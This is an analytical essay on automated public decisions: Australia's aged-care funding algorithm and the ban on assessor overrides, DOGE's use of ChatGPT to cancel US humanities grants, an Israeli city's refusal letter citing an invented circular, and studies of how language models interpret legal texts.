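Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires whoever decides a person's funding level to follow the criteria, methods or procedures prescribed in delegated rules. Section 81-10 of those rules, the Aged Care Rules 2025, sets the criteria for each level. The department concluded that an assessor could not choose a level other than the one those criteria gave. On 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, it issued a new edition of the assessors' manual, which allowed overrides only for residential care and for short-term programmes such as end-of-life care.

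An assessor who thinks level 4 is too low for someone may therefore be able to recommend a nursing home instead, but not level 5, even though the programme is meant to keep people at home.

Less than two weeks before the Act took effect, officials were still exchanging example scenarios for the guidance, and one wrote that the draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department also prepared a reply in case anyone asked how it would know the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The reply was that the algorithm drew on data from more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the form, and that the department would monitor the results. It would also monitor use of the override button and raise any improper use with the assessors' employers.

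Paul Scarr, a senator on the committee that scrutinises delegated rules, complained that section 81-10 does not mention overrides. In his *Senate Speech* (2026), he added that nothing before the committee had suggested that guidelines would prevent them. But a rule can prohibit overrides without mentioning them. If it puts everyone who meets certain criteria in level 4, an official who puts one of them in level 5 has broken it. Still, the wording helps explain how senators could miss the change.

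The department's reading is weaker for the third layer of the algorithm. One of its officials noted that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third. Unless the Rules adopt the equations in some other way, it is hard to see why the equations should bind an assessor as strictly as the criteria in the Rules. The Ombudsman nevertheless agreed with the department that assessors currently have no authority to replace the tool's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

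### Consistency and clinical judgement

The government mainly argues that people with similar needs should get the same funding, whoever assesses them. The worry about human discretion is reasonable, because officials applying the same law can reach very different decisions, as Engstrom's example of American disability adjudicators shows.

The department also says that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it fairly. If assessors raised ten people by one level each, it would cost an extra A$53,000 to A$200,000 a year, and the larger sum would support 18 people at the lowest level. Even if overriding priorities uses no extra money, moving one person up the queue moves others down. Labor senator Anita Green argued that "unfettered discretion" for assessors could make the system less fair and slow access to care.

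But money may not be the main constraint. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP, told the House in November that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, although more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. The Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, replied that providers had been slow to expand. If he is right, raising one person's level of help could still take hours of care from someone else.

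Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm, the Hindustan Times article reports. Scarr quoted a critic, apparently Henderson, who said that disallowing overrides was the worst thing the government had done.

Critics also doubt that the tool is accurate enough to make the final decision. To validate it properly, researchers would assess many people, find out what care they need, and check whether that care led to good results. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts used the answers on the form to estimate how much support a person would need. An algorithm built this way can at best reproduce what experts would recommend for a typical person with those answers, while an assessor may know something about the actual person that the form leaves out.

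The article also warns that errors in the 11 questionnaires compound. If each questionnaire gave the right score 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right in only 57% of cases (0.95¹¹). This calculation overstates how often funding would be wrong, because assessors do not use every questionnaire for everyone, a score that is too high can offset one that is too low, and an error changes the funding only if it moves the person into a different level.

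Banning overrides may also produce less consistency than the government hopes. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but assessors may enter different ones. An assessor who disagrees with the result has a motive to change the answers, much as Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data. The override function prompts assessors for a reason, so the department can count and study overrides. Detecting an assessor who had exaggerated a risk of falls would be much harder.

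### What the 22,000 assessments tested

The department collected 22,002 assessments over three months from April 2023 to build the classification system. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The firm did not review the algorithm, and said it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It advised that such systems should run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding.

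The trial collected little data on some conditions. On each of the depression and incontinence scales, fewer than 3% of participants (at most 660 people) had a result, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for using it. Assessors rarely tested memory and thinking during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Critics say the tool may underestimate cognitive needs. The lack of data could be one reason, but the trial cannot show whether it is.

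Aged Care Guide, a website about care services, reported that a Senate hearing was told nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department points to the trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had therefore tested a way of collecting answers, but not the final algorithm under a law that made its results binding.

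### Why a 59% success rate is not an error rate

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. Aged Care Guide gives the following outcomes, which date from July.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
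| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

The department decided 224 requests for review on their merits and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59%. People who are satisfied with their result have no reason to request a review, so this figure cannot be taken as the tool's error rate for all applicants.

Two invented tools can illustrate the problem. Each classifies 100,000 people, and both produce the same review results as the real one.

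| | Accurate tool | Inaccurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| People with a wrong result | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| People with a right result | 99,000 | 70,000 |
| Wrong results reviewed and changed | 132 | 132 |
| Right results reviewed and affirmed | 92 | 92 |
| Success rate on review | 59% | 59% |
| Error rate | 1% | 30% |

Among people with a wrong result, 13% obtain a review if the tool is accurate, but only 0.4% do if it is inaccurate. The success rate cannot show which tool the government has. Applicants often do not know how the tool reached its result, so a low rate of complaint would not be surprising. The success rate also misses people whose funding is too high, because they are unlikely to complain.

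The 59% success rate is uncertain even as a measure of how often applicants deserve to win, because it leaves out the 215 withdrawn requests. If the department had decided those too, the rate could have been anywhere from 30%, if all had failed, to 79%, if all had succeeded. Applicants may have withdrawn because they gave up on a good case or because they learned that theirs was weak.

A changed decision does not always mean that the algorithm was at fault, because the assessor may have entered a wrong answer. An affirmed decision can leave a clinical mistake in place, because the rules appear to bind the reviewer as well as the assessor. A reviewer who finds that every answer is accurate may have to confirm a level that both consider too low. The South African applicant who received a gift from her brother faced the same difficulty.

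The department could estimate the error rate by having clinicians reassess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's result. If the clinicians disagreed with the tool in 40 cases out of 400, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 7% and 13%. Experts also disagree with one another, so two clinicians would need to assess each person independently to avoid counting that disagreement as the tool's error.

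### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Anderson published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

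His harshest finding, reported by the local news outlet Orange City Life, was that the health department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. He added that it had not understood what framework it was meant to create. The department had less excuse than DEWR in the job-seeker case, because it had written the rules and commissioned the software for the same reform.

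Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt. The first was to give people a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and to publish the business rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them. The second was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. He wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box".

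A year earlier, a department official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair. The equations are simple enough to follow for someone who has them, but until 6 October 2026 the department had not adequately explained to the public how the algorithm turned answers into results. That day it published information about the funding algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

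The department had also failed to check whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their work requires, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which draws on a Guardian report. Letting an assessor without clinical training override the tool is risky, but a tool that depends on that assessor's answers is no more reliable.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one was to change the law so that the official deciding a case could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. He also called for an independent review of the system, stronger audits and clearer information about how to challenge a result.

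The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson regarded many of them as inappropriate. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint that their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite having a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These complaints are good evidence that the tool sometimes fails badly, and they support giving somebody the power to correct it, but they cannot show how often it fails.

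### The override bill and the government's alternative

In June 2026, Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent David Pocock co-sponsored it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) describes the bill as letting qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Most overrides would therefore raise someone's funding or shorten their wait, which helps explain why the government worried about disadvantaging others.

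The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Rae responded by promising that the government would devise its own form of human intervention, as Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. In August, Labor moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House.

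Under the government's alternative, assessors can refer a result to the System Governor (the Act's title for the head of the health department), who may change it in exceptional circumstances. The government expects referrals to begin in January 2027.

| | Override in the Senate's bill | Government's escalation route |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the result | A qualified assessor | The System Governor |
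| When | During the assessment | After a referral |
| Grounds | The tool has underestimated needs or priority | Exceptional circumstances |

A central office that receives every referral could treat similar cases alike and notice recurring faults. But the Ombudsman found that the department had made too little use of complaints to identify such faults. The narrow grounds for referral are a greater weakness. If the tool underestimates an ordinary illness in thousands of people, none of their cases is exceptional, so referral would not help the people most clearly affected by a systematic error. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough.

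On 26 November a Senate committee recommended changing the law immediately to allow overrides, and extended its inquiry by a year. Parliament finished sitting for the year that week, so the ban was still in force at the start of December. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

### When the two chambers disagree

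Only one of Parliament's two chambers, the Senate, had voted for the bill when Anne Webster, an opposition MP, said that "Parliament has sent an unmistakable message" in favour of human decisions (The Nationals, *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*). An Australian bill needs the support of both chambers to become law, so the Aged Care Act 2024 is still the democratic decision in force, and an assessor who accepts the tool's result is following that Act.

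The Senate's vote still has some democratic weight. Senators win their seats by proportional representation, which gives smaller parties a share of seats closer to their share of the vote, and every party except Labor supported the bill. But each state elects the same number of senators whatever its population, so a vote in Tasmania carries far more weight than one in New South Wales. The House represents people more equally, and its majority decides who governs and answers for the budget. Neither chamber's claim to speak for voters is strong enough to justify disregarding the other.

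It is also doubtful that either chamber ever chose to abolish the override. The Act left the criteria to delegated rules, the rules did not mention overrides, and the department stated the ban in a manual the day before the system started. Either chamber can usually disallow delegated rules within a limited time, so the Senate might have acted without the House if senators had seen the effect of section 81-10 earlier. But disallowing the section would also have removed the criteria for the funding levels, so assessors would have needed new ones.

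The tool's results could also comply with the Act's text but conflict with its purpose, if they systematically gave people too little help to stay at home. The complaints make this plausible, but neither the department nor the Ombudsman has done the clinical test needed to establish it.

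## US humanities grants: ChatGPT applied to money Congress had voted

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded for books, archives, museums and research. Congress had voted the money, more than $100 million. Two men from outside the endowment decided which grants to cancel, partly by asking ChatGPT whether a grant had anything to do with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

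Australian officials claimed to be applying the law when they used software to collect debts, impose penalties and ration care. In the American case, the president's staff used software to undo spending that Congress had approved. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the staff had acted unlawfully. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) reconstructed what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn pretrial testimony.

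### Who chose the grants and who signed

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI "to the maximum extent allowed by law". Five weeks later he told agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body he had set up inside his own office.

The endowment's staff first rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology".

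Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or on grants before that year. Without using AI, Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and listed the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet of 1,295 awards titled "Biden Grants".

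Fox then used ChatGPT to look for reasons to cancel grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He copied its answers into a spreadsheet, combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the resulting lists to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons.

On 1 April McDonald emailed DOGE asking it to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The day before the email, Fox had told McDonald that they were under pressure "from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no pressure and that Fox's claim was a tactic to hurry McDonald along.

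DOGE wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the endowment. It told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and had failed to comply with their terms. The letters mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and gave McDonald's email address for urgent questions.

DOGE sent most of the letters within three weeks of that first meeting. It spared about 40 Biden-era grants, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh said DOGE worked fast so that government employees could not delay it. An administration that wants to undo a spending programme normally needs the programme's own staff to review the files, and those staff know the law and may object, but Fox and Cavanaugh could do without them. The endowment's chief information officer told one grantee that he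 and other staff had not realised what was happening.

### The question put to ChatGPT

Fox pasted the short description of each grant into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh read none of the applications.

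The words "at all" made it very easy for a grant to get a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum's exhibition on whaling, an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome and a project to digitise old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. The whaling exhibition may have got a yes because the museum had described it as "inclusive". The yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building codes is harder to explain. ChatGPT summarised that project, added "#DEI" and gave no other reason. Its explanation was about 50% longer than Fox had allowed.

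McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had given Fox the answers Fox seemed to want. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. It said yes to a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no to a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss literature about war. McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The two descriptions differed in other ways too, so a better test would change only the words "Chinese American". Fox would also have had to ask each question several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

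### What Congress had asked for

One of the cancelled grants was for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The application had already been through the endowment's usual process, in which a panel of experts reviews each application, the staff make a recommendation, and the National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chair and 26 private citizens, makes another. With narrow exceptions, the chair may not approve or reject an application without hearing from the council. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

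The founding statute also covers grantees who substantially fail to do what the money was for. For example, the chair can hold the failure against them in future applications. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the endowment for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations. In the examples he gave, the grantee had broken the terms of the grant.

| Question about the anthology | Who decides | Evidence | Answer |
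|---|---|---|---|
| Does it deserve a grant? | The chair, after expert review | Full application | Yes |
| Has the grantee failed to do the work? | The chair | Reports on spending and progress | DOGE did not ask |
| Does it "relate at all to DEI"? | Fox, using ChatGPT | Short description | Yes |

ChatGPT's reason was that the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust" and highlights "witnessing, memory, and resilience". This summarizes the book fairly without criticizing it. The statute defines the humanities to include literature and history, so the same summary could have appeared in a recommendation to fund the book.

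For other grants, DOGE's question nearly reversed the statute. Congress authorised the endowment to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including minority and tribal cultures, and told the chair to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. One grant would have paid to digitise African American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it preserved "underrepresented voices", a phrase close to the statute's wording.

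Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI, so it had no way to separate the projects Congress wanted from those the president opposed. A defender of the cancellations could say that "diversity" in the statute means something milder than DEI meant to the administration in 2025. That may be true of some grants, but Fox didn't include that distinction in his prompt.

### The government's defence

The government argued that it was carrying out the priorities of an elected president and saving money. It quoted Justice Rehnquist, who wrote in 1983 that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider its programmes. McMahon pointed out that the government had left out Rehnquist's condition that the agency stay "within the bounds established by Congress".

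The argument has some force, because voters choose the president as well as Congress, and a new president may legitimately prefer different scholarship. McMahon accepted that an administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. Trump could have asked Congress to amend the statute or vote less money. But winning the election did not repeal the statute, just as the Australian coalition's manifesto did not make Robodebt lawful.

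The scholarly groups that sued argued more broadly that the executive has no constitutional power to block or delay spending because of the president's preferences, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. McMahon's ruling covers only grants the endowment had already awarded. In 2025 she dismissed the groups' complaints about closed programmes and staff cuts, so the case does not settle whether an administration may leave the endowment too weak to award new grants.

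The government also argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon compared this defence to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs citing court cases invented by AI do not escape punishment by blaming the software.

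She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. This did not depend on whether Fox agreed with ChatGPT's classifications, but he did, testifying that a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI".

### Three grounds for the ruling

The first ground was that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave power over them to the endowment's chair, whom the Senate must confirm, and gave DOGE none. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the constitution had given him that power. McMahon applied the same principle to Trump's orders, which assigned the decisions to agency heads and an advisory role to DOGE. In another case, the government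 had assured the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McDonald claimed to have been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not.

The cancellations also violated freedom of speech. The government can choose its own message, and Congress can decide which activities to subsidise. But the endowment pays scholars to express their own ideas, and officials may not take such grants away because they dislike those ideas. McMahon found that DOGE had penalised grantees for their supposed support of DEI and for their association with the Biden administration.

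McMahon concluded that DOGE had cancelled the grants because it believed they expressed a disfavoured view, and that this was unlawful even when the belief was mistaken. The government could therefore not defend the cancellations by objecting that an edition of Roman laws takes no position on DEI, or that an anthology about the Holocaust has a subject but not necessarily a viewpoint.

Finally, DOGE had denied grantees equal protection of the law. The government needs an exceptionally strong reason to classify people by race or religion, and a strong one to classify them by sex. Fox's search terms included "Black", "Indigenous" and "Gay". When lawyers asked him why a documentary on a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War counted as DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race". This ground may be easier to challenge than DOGE's lack of authority, because DOGE sorted projects by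 the people they were about, and a scholar who lost a grant might not belong to the group studied.

All three grounds would probably stand even if Fox had never used ChatGPT. It would have made more difference if McDonald had really made the decisions.

| Ground | If DOGE had used no AI | If McDonald had decided, using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Stands | Much weaker; the chair has some power over grants |
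| Free speech | Stands; DOGE still targeted DEI and "Biden Grants" | Stands |
| Equal protection | Stands on the search terms, with less evidence | Stands |

ChatGPT may not have changed the outcome for many grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 for cancellation, and McMahon counted 1,057 that it had cancelled as DEI. If those figures cover the same pool, DOGE cancelled about 420 grants without that label and spared about 40, so a grant without the label still had about a 91% chance of cancellation (420 ÷ 460). McMahon wrote that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 for their connection with DEI alone, but it would probably have cancelled most of them anyway as "Biden Grants".

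The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually, but McMahon did not decide that claim. The Supreme Court had suggested in emergency orders in 2025 that such claims might not belong in her court. How officials used ChatGPT would have mattered more to this claim, because a court would have had to decide whether a yes or no from ChatGPT about an undefined term can count as a reason. The judgment therefore makes officials answerable for what an AI system produces, but does not settle how carefully they must use one.

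### After the judgment

The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced that the court had ordered every grant reinstated. McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and told it to withdraw the letters. But she did not order it to pay the grantees immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Grantees who do not get their money may have to sue again in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government.

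The delay also does harm. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft and the trade in antiquities. The endowment had required her to take a year's leave to write it. The grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The government's best argument on appeal may be that the case belongs in a different court. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote in one of the 2025 emergency orders, thought that an ordinary federal court probably could not hear challenges to grant terminations.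 McMahon found her case different because her ruling rests on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. If a higher court disagreed, the grantees could lose without any court finding that the cancellations were lawful.

### Who is to blame for a machine that learns?

The government's defence resembles a serious philosophical argument that Andreas Matthias made in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. A manufacturer answers for faulty brakes, and a driver who ignores a warning light answers for the crash. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for behaviour they could not control.

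The argument seems to fit this case at first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not choose the grants. Fox did not know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI, and nobody had written down its criteria.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and those responsible for it.

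McDonald could easily have become such a person. His name was on letters he had not written, which gave reasons he had not chosen, and his was the only address grantees could write to. McMahon avoided this mistake by asking who had actually controlled the decisions. McDonald still deserves some of the blame, because he objected to some of the cancellations but then let DOGE use his name.

A common reply to Matthias is that whoever deploys a system answers for what it does. They decide whether to use it, and if they cannot predict its behaviour, they can test it first or leave it alone. This reply is convincing in Fox's case. His spreadsheet held about 1,160 descriptions. Even if ChatGPT's answers had averaged 180 characters, they would have come to about 35,000 words, which one person could read in three hours. Anyone who read them would have come across the answers about the plastics industry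 and the Boston Pops. Fox did not need to know how ChatGPT worked to see that some of its answers made no sense.

Matthias's argument is stronger when the official was careful. Suppose an agency defines its terms, tests a system on a thousand old cases and has experts check the results, and the system still fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. It would be harsh to call the official who approved it negligent, but the agency should still reverse the ruling and repay the person it harmed. McMahon's rule allows for this because it treats the output as the government's own even if nobody was careless.

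Her judgment held the government responsible for the cancellations but did not punish anyone. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the orders bind the government and the two men owe nothing personally.

### How the method came to light

A more practical gap can also arise when nobody outside the government finds out how it reached a ruling. In April 2025 a grantee received a letter that contained false or vague reasons and no sign that anyone had used ChatGPT. The law on who is to blame does not help people who don't know how their case was decided.

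The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. They contained no criteria for choosing grants and nothing about ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to add to it, and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. About 3,700 more documents followed, and McMahon later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

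In a 2025 opinion, before discovery, McMahon had held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their argument that DOGE lacked authority. The emails and testimony later led her to rule in their favour on that point.

The plaintiffs put videos of the depositions online, and McMahon ordered them taken down after the government reported harassment and death threats against Fox and Cavanaugh, according to the technology site Techdirt. Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that in March 2026 she allowed the plaintiffs to post them again because the two men had been acting as public officials.

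Using ChatGPT made the reasoning easier to prove. An official who skims grant descriptions and crosses out the ones he dislikes may leave no record of why. Fox's spreadsheet recorded a question, an answer and a reason for each grant he put to ChatGPT, and McMahon quoted dozens of them. But grantees could not use this record until a court made the government produce it.

Few of them could have forced it to do so on their own. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, was still owed $10,000 when DOGE cancelled his grant. A year of litigation against the federal government would almost certainly cost more than that. But he sued alongside the Authors Guild, which has more than 14,000 members. The other plaintiffs included the Modern Language Association, with more than 20,000 members, and the American Historical Association, with more than 10,400. Suing together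 also made more sense because one set of depositions could cover more than 1,400 grants.

Most people who receive automated rulings are less able to challenge them than a professor is. A job seeker in Australia or a grant applicant in South Africa has less money and seldom belongs to an association with lawyers. South African applicants got to court because a think tank and a campaign group took up their case. The 964 Australians who unlawfully lost their payments had to wait until the department's outside lawyers noticed the error.

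DOGE could have disclosed ChatGPT's answers much more easily at the start. It already had them in a spreadsheet and could have copied the relevant one into each letter. The editor of the Holocaust anthology would then have known in April 2025 what the plaintiffs' lawyers spent months getting the government to reveal.

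## Language models as readers of the law: an Israeli case and the experiments

In May 2025 the Israeli city of Ramat Gan refused to provide a boy in special education with transport to school from his father's home. Its letter quoted three sections of a Ministry of Education circular that did not exist. On 22 March 2026 Israel's Supreme Court concluded that the city had used artificial intelligence without checking the output. It ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels in legal costs, or about $9,600 according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality’s Reckless Use of AI* (2026).

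In Ramat Gan, the software apparently supplied the rule as well as applying it, whereas in most of the earlier cases people supplied the rule. Even when an official gives a language model the actual text of a law, the answer depends on how the model interprets vague words. Researchers have tested how stable these interpretations are and how they compare with judges'.

### The circular nobody had issued

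The boy's parents live apart, and he spends eight days of every fourteen with his mother and six with his father. According to the Israeli Supreme Court's *Appeal Petition/Administrative Claim 63194-08-25 Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026), the city first approved transport from the father's flat. It reversed that decision in September 2023 because it thought the separation agreement gave the mother custody. The father applied again in April 2025, this time through a lawyer. The city's refusal in May cited the circular by number and date, along with three judgments. The lawyer could not find the circular, so he asked the ministry, which had never heard of it.

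Noam Sohlberg, the court's vice president, looked up the judgments. The two he discussed exist but do not contain what the city claimed. The city later cited an invented Supreme Court judgment in its court papers. Even after Sohlberg had asked it about AI, it cited another real judgment for a ruling that was not in it. The city had called its errors technical, and its lawyer partly blamed interns. Sohlberg inferred from the pattern of errors that AI had been used.

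By then the boy had his transport. The city had agreed to provide it in July 2025, without accepting that it was obliged to. The appeal was only about costs, and no court decided whether the ministry's genuine rules entitled him to the service. The city had also refused him in 2023 for much the same reason, so the software may have supplied the justification for the later refusal without changing the outcome. This casts doubt on Judge Gila Kanfi-Steinitz's view that a human official would certainly have decided differently.

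One letter with an invented rule is an isolated error. If an official had kept it as a template, every separated parent in the city would have been subject to the same invented rule, and the rulings would have systematically conflicted with the ministry's real rule.

Israeli police made the same mistake in a dispute over a suspect's phone, citing legal clauses that ChatGPT had made up, according to Ynet's *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*. The problem was well known by then. *Hallucinating Law* (Dahl, 2024) reported high rates of invented legal facts after putting more than 200,000 queries to each of several older models, including GPT-3.5.

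### Why such refusals rarely reach a judge

Sohlberg considered the city's letter to the father worse than the court papers lawyers file with invented citations. In court, the other side's lawyer will probably look up a citation, and if not, the judge will. Someone who receives an official letter at home has neither safeguard. The letter looks well reasoned, most people cannot check it, and they accept the refusal without learning that anything was wrong. The Israeli Supreme Court expected the people with the least knowledge and money to suffer most.

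An agency therefore has little reason to be careful. Suppose one recipient in 200 discovers the fabrication and sues. An award of 3,000 shekels would cost the agency an average of 15 shekels for each unchecked letter, which is probably less than the cost of checking it. An award of 30,000 shekels would raise the average to 150. Sohlberg used this kind of reasoning to justify stricter review and larger remedies in the few cases that reach a court.

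Sohlberg also held that an agency may use AI to help draft a decision but must verify both the decision and the reasons. As long as such systems still invent things, the agency may not base a decision wholly or almost wholly on their output without any check. An official who does so has not considered the case, which makes the decision legally arbitrary. He left open whether agencies could do without human involvement if the systems became more reliable than people.

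Some commentators have attributed more to the judgment than it contains. Sohlberg wrote that a duty of transparency about AI did not yet exist in Israeli law and that there might be good reason to create one, but law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) lists such transparency among the new duties.

Kanfi-Steinitz went further in a separate opinion that her two colleagues did not join. An Israeli agency may not delegate its powers without explicit authority. She compared permissible help from software to using a calculator, a database or a drafting tool. But when the software makes the decision, the agency may have unlawfully delegated its power, in effect partly to the private company that built the system. In her view, the decision could then be invalid even if its reasons were sound.

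She thought an official's formal approval would not fix this. The official needs to know the system well enough to recognise its mistakes, and needs the authority to reject its answer. She also noticed that the father might never have discovered the fault if the city had sent a refusal without reasons, because the invented quotations gave his lawyer something to look up.

### One question in nine wordings

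A false citation is easy to expose by checking whether the circular exists, but it is harder to show that a model has misread a real law.

American judges often interpret a text by its ordinary meaning, or how an ordinary speaker would understand it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the word "landscaping" in a case about whether an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that a model trained on vast amounts of everyday writing might show how people use a word. He still opposes letting a model decide the case, according to a Harvard Law School report on a panel discussion.

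If Newsom's reasoning is right, rewording the question should not change the answer. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, took five contract disputes and had each question rephrased 2,000 times. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing, and also on the model and how he extracted its answer.

Purushothama and colleagues then tested many more disputes with fewer wordings, giving 15 models 138 short insurance problems in nine wordings each. One problem was whether a GPS device damaged inside a car is a car "accessory". Some wordings had the model decide whether the policy covered the person, some had it agree or disagree with a statement, and others had it choose between options A and B. A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and problem.

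That is about what tossing coins would produce. Nine tosses all land the same way once in 256 attempts, or about 8 times in 2,070. But the models differed widely. GPT-4, the strongest in the test, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 problems, compared with about five expected from coin tosses. GPT-4 therefore often favored one answer, but an awkward wording could change it.

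The test was also hard. Some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. The researchers took the first word each model produced as its answer, so the models could not reason before answering. Most of the models were small, and the researchers chose ones with little training beyond the basics.

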